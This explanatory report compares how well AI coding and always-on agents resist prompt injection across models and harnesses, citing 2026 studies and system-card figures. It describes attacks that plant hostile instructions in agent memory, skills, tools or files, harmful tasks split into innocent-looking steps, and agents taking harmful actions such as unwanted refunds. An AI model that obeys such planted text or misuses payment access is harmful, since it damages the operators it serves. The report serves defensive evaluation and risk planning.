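In *HarnessSafe*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested agents that included coding agents. In each of 328 cases, they planted hostile content in an agent's memory, skills, tools or shared files and checked whether it caused harm during a later, harmless request. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 3.96% of cases in Codex, 5.20% in OpenClaw and 16.93% in Claude Code. With different models in Claude Code, the rate ranged from 1.27% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 54.26% for MiniMax M2.5.

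OpenClaw did better than Claude Code with the same model, but the test left out their permission rules. Zhang and colleagues ran every product with its most permissive unattended settings, so they compared how the harnesses handle text and stored state. With its limits off, Codex did only slightly better than OpenClaw, and OpenClaw ran fewer of the cases because it doesn't support all of them. Sol may have done badly in Claude Code because Anthropic designed that harness for its own models, but one model is too little evidence to tell.

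The safer harness can even differ between two versions of a model. *AgentHazard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested models on harmful tasks divided into steps that each look legitimate. Kimi-K2 completed 71.1% of them in OpenClaw and 24.6% in Claude Code, while Kimi-K2.5 completed 50.0% in OpenClaw and 78.3% in Claude Code. Of the six models tested in both harnesses, three completed more of the harmful tasks in Claude Code, which contradicts Feng and colleagues' statement that rates were consistently higher in OpenClaw.

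These reversals make it hard to interpret a comparison in which the model and the harness change together. *Beyond the Payload* (2026), a study of hostile text in code repositories, found the highest attack rates with Codex and OpenAI's models, and the lowest with Claude Code and Sonnet 4.6. A buyer can use that result to choose between the two packages, but can't tell from it whether the model or the harness caused the difference. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) recommends that every published safety result name both the model and the harness configuration. It cites research in which results varied more between harnesses than between models, and changing the harness reversed the models' ranking.

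### What a stricter harness costs

A harness that blocks more attacks may also complete fewer tasks. *AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured both in seven harnesses with their default settings. The table covers attempts to put a malicious instruction or skill in the agent's stored files. SeClaw and ZeroClaw are OpenClaw-like agents whose developers put security first.

| Harness | GPT-5.4: attacks that succeeded | GPT-5.4: tasks completed | Sonnet 4.5: attacks that succeeded | Sonnet 4.5: tasks completed |
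|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 64.7% | 76.0% | 62.0% | 76.0% |
| NemoClaw | 37.3% | 68.7% | 60.0% | 76.0% |
| ZeroClaw | 11.3% | 57.3% | 18.7% | 75.3% |
| SeClaw | 9.3% | 39.3% | 6.0% | 50.0% |
| Codex | 65.0% | 61.7% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Claude Code | Not tested | Not tested | 26.7% | 56.7% |

With GPT-5.4, moving from OpenClaw to SeClaw prevented most of the attacks but nearly halved the number of completed tasks. With Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, ZeroClaw cut successful attacks by more than two thirds and completed almost as many tasks as OpenClaw. But ZeroClaw's protection depended heavily on the model. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, 63.3% of attacks still succeeded in ZeroClaw, compared with 20.0% in SeClaw.

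Codex did no better than OpenClaw on this measure, despite its sandbox. This is probably because the attack only has to change a file that the agent is allowed to write to, which a sandbox wouldn't normally block. NemoClaw's wrapper made almost no difference with Sonnet 4.5, probably for the same reason. Both sandboxes could still limit what the agent later does with the planted instruction.

The absolute rates are high partly because the researchers kept attacks that had already worked with DeepSeek V4 Pro in OpenClaw, which also makes that combination look worse than the others. On the older AgentDojo test, attacks on GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.5 succeeded no more than 1% of the time. Operators therefore can't assume they will see the same rate as in any one test, though comparisons within a test are more useful.

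*EvoSafeHarness* (2026) suggests fitting the checks to the model. It uses software to design a set of checks for a particular model and type of work. With Sonnet 4.6, a light policy and two checks on the meaning of an action reduced the attack success rate to zero on new cases. GLM-5, which was easier to deceive, needed more fixed rules and a record of where data had come from. The checks also varied with the type of work. For file work they focused on commands and paths, while for finance they had to track past transactions and distinguish trades from money leaving the account. An operator who switches to a cheaper model may therefore also need to tighten the permissions.

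### How small failure rates add up

If each attack independently has the same chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *n* attacks succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 0.1%, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attacks is about 63%.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
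| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% | More than 99.9% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | More than 99.9% | More than 99.9% |

A model that is ten times harder to deceive can face ten times as many attacks at about the same risk. This matters more for an always-on agent because strangers decide how often it is attacked. Someone who sends the invoice mailbox ten hostile emails a day reaches 1,000 attempts in 100 days, at almost no cost. A programmer who uses a coding agent on one project for an hour gives an attacker far fewer chances, unless the project itself contains hostile text that the agent reads in every session.

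Real attempts are not independent, though. The Opus 5 system card reports results from a set of 1,130 attacks, built on the public competition that *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes. A single attempt succeeded 3.1% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.2% against Opus 5. An attacker succeeded at least once in 15 attempts 20.0% of the time against Sol and 2.0% against Opus 5. If attempts were independent, Sol's 15-attempt figure would have been about 38%.

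The same card reports a more extreme example from tests where Opus 5 operated a computer through its screen. Attackers made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios. About 15 of the 2,800 attempts succeeded (0.54%), all in one scenario. If each attempt had independently had a 0.54% chance of success, attackers would have succeeded at least once in about nine scenarios. The actual success rate was about 7.5% in one scenario and zero in the other 13, so the average describes neither well.

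This clustering helps an operator if the agent's work contains no such weak spot and hurts if it does. An attacker gains little by repeating an attack that the model reliably refuses, but an attack that works once will probably keep working, both on the same agent and on other people's agents with the same model and harness. Attackers also learn from their failures and choose their best method, so the average over a test set can understate the danger. If Rehberger's 80% applied independently to each try, at least one of two tries would succeed 96% of the time.

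The attack success rate also depends on the kind of work. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. An always-on assistant with both a shell and a browser does both kinds of work, so its operator should plan for the higher success rates.

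A more capable model is also not necessarily harder to deceive. In the public competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a difficult science exam, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi.

### How often an attack works and how much it can do

The expected loss from prompt injection is roughly the number of attempts times the chance that each succeeds times the damage from each success. The model mostly affects the chance of success, and the agent's access mostly determines the damage.

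A business can have more security failures and still lose less money if its agent has access to less. Suppose, using invented figures, that two businesses each receive 1,000 hostile emails. The first uses a strong model that fails 0.1% of the time, in an agent with access to the owner's whole account, and each successful attack costs $50,000. It should expect one successful attack and a loss of $50,000. The second uses a weaker model that fails 1% of the time, but its agent can reach only a backed-up folder of invoices, and each successful attack costs $1,000. It should expect ten successful attacks and a total loss of $10,000.

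Most of the tests above measure only the chance that an attack succeeds, so leaking one invoice would count the same as leaking a whole mailbox. Zhang and colleagues state that their safety score does not measure how severe the harm is.

Anthropic's review of real sessions comes closer to separating how often harm occurs from how bad it is, because it counts how many sessions pass each level on a scale of harm. The scale runs from 0, for a reversible change inside the project, to 10, for irreversible harm to a whole company, such as leaking all its source code. Something like deleting rows from a live database scores 7. However, the sessions came from ordinary use, not controlled attacks.

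In live tests of OpenClaw by Wang, Tu and colleagues, the agent sometimes took harmful actions even before anyone had altered its memory. Because it had a Stripe login, those actions could include refunds. An agent with the same model but no Stripe login could fail just as often but could not issue refunds.

Willison concludes from the auto mode results that he wants to run agents without access to data or tools that someone could use to cause harm. This restriction is arguably too strict for a programmer who uses one of the best models for short sessions on public code, because it gives up useful work to prevent failures that those models now rarely make. It is easier to justify for an always-on agent with a payment login, whose owner would otherwise be relying on a low failure rate that a new attack could quickly raise.

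Access limits also hold when the model changes. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, replacing Sonnet 4.6 with MiniMax M2.5 inside Claude Code raised the attack success rate from about 1% to 54%. A user might make a similar switch to save money and not notice that the agent had become easier to attack. If the operating system confines the agent to the invoice folder, it can't open the tax return with either model.
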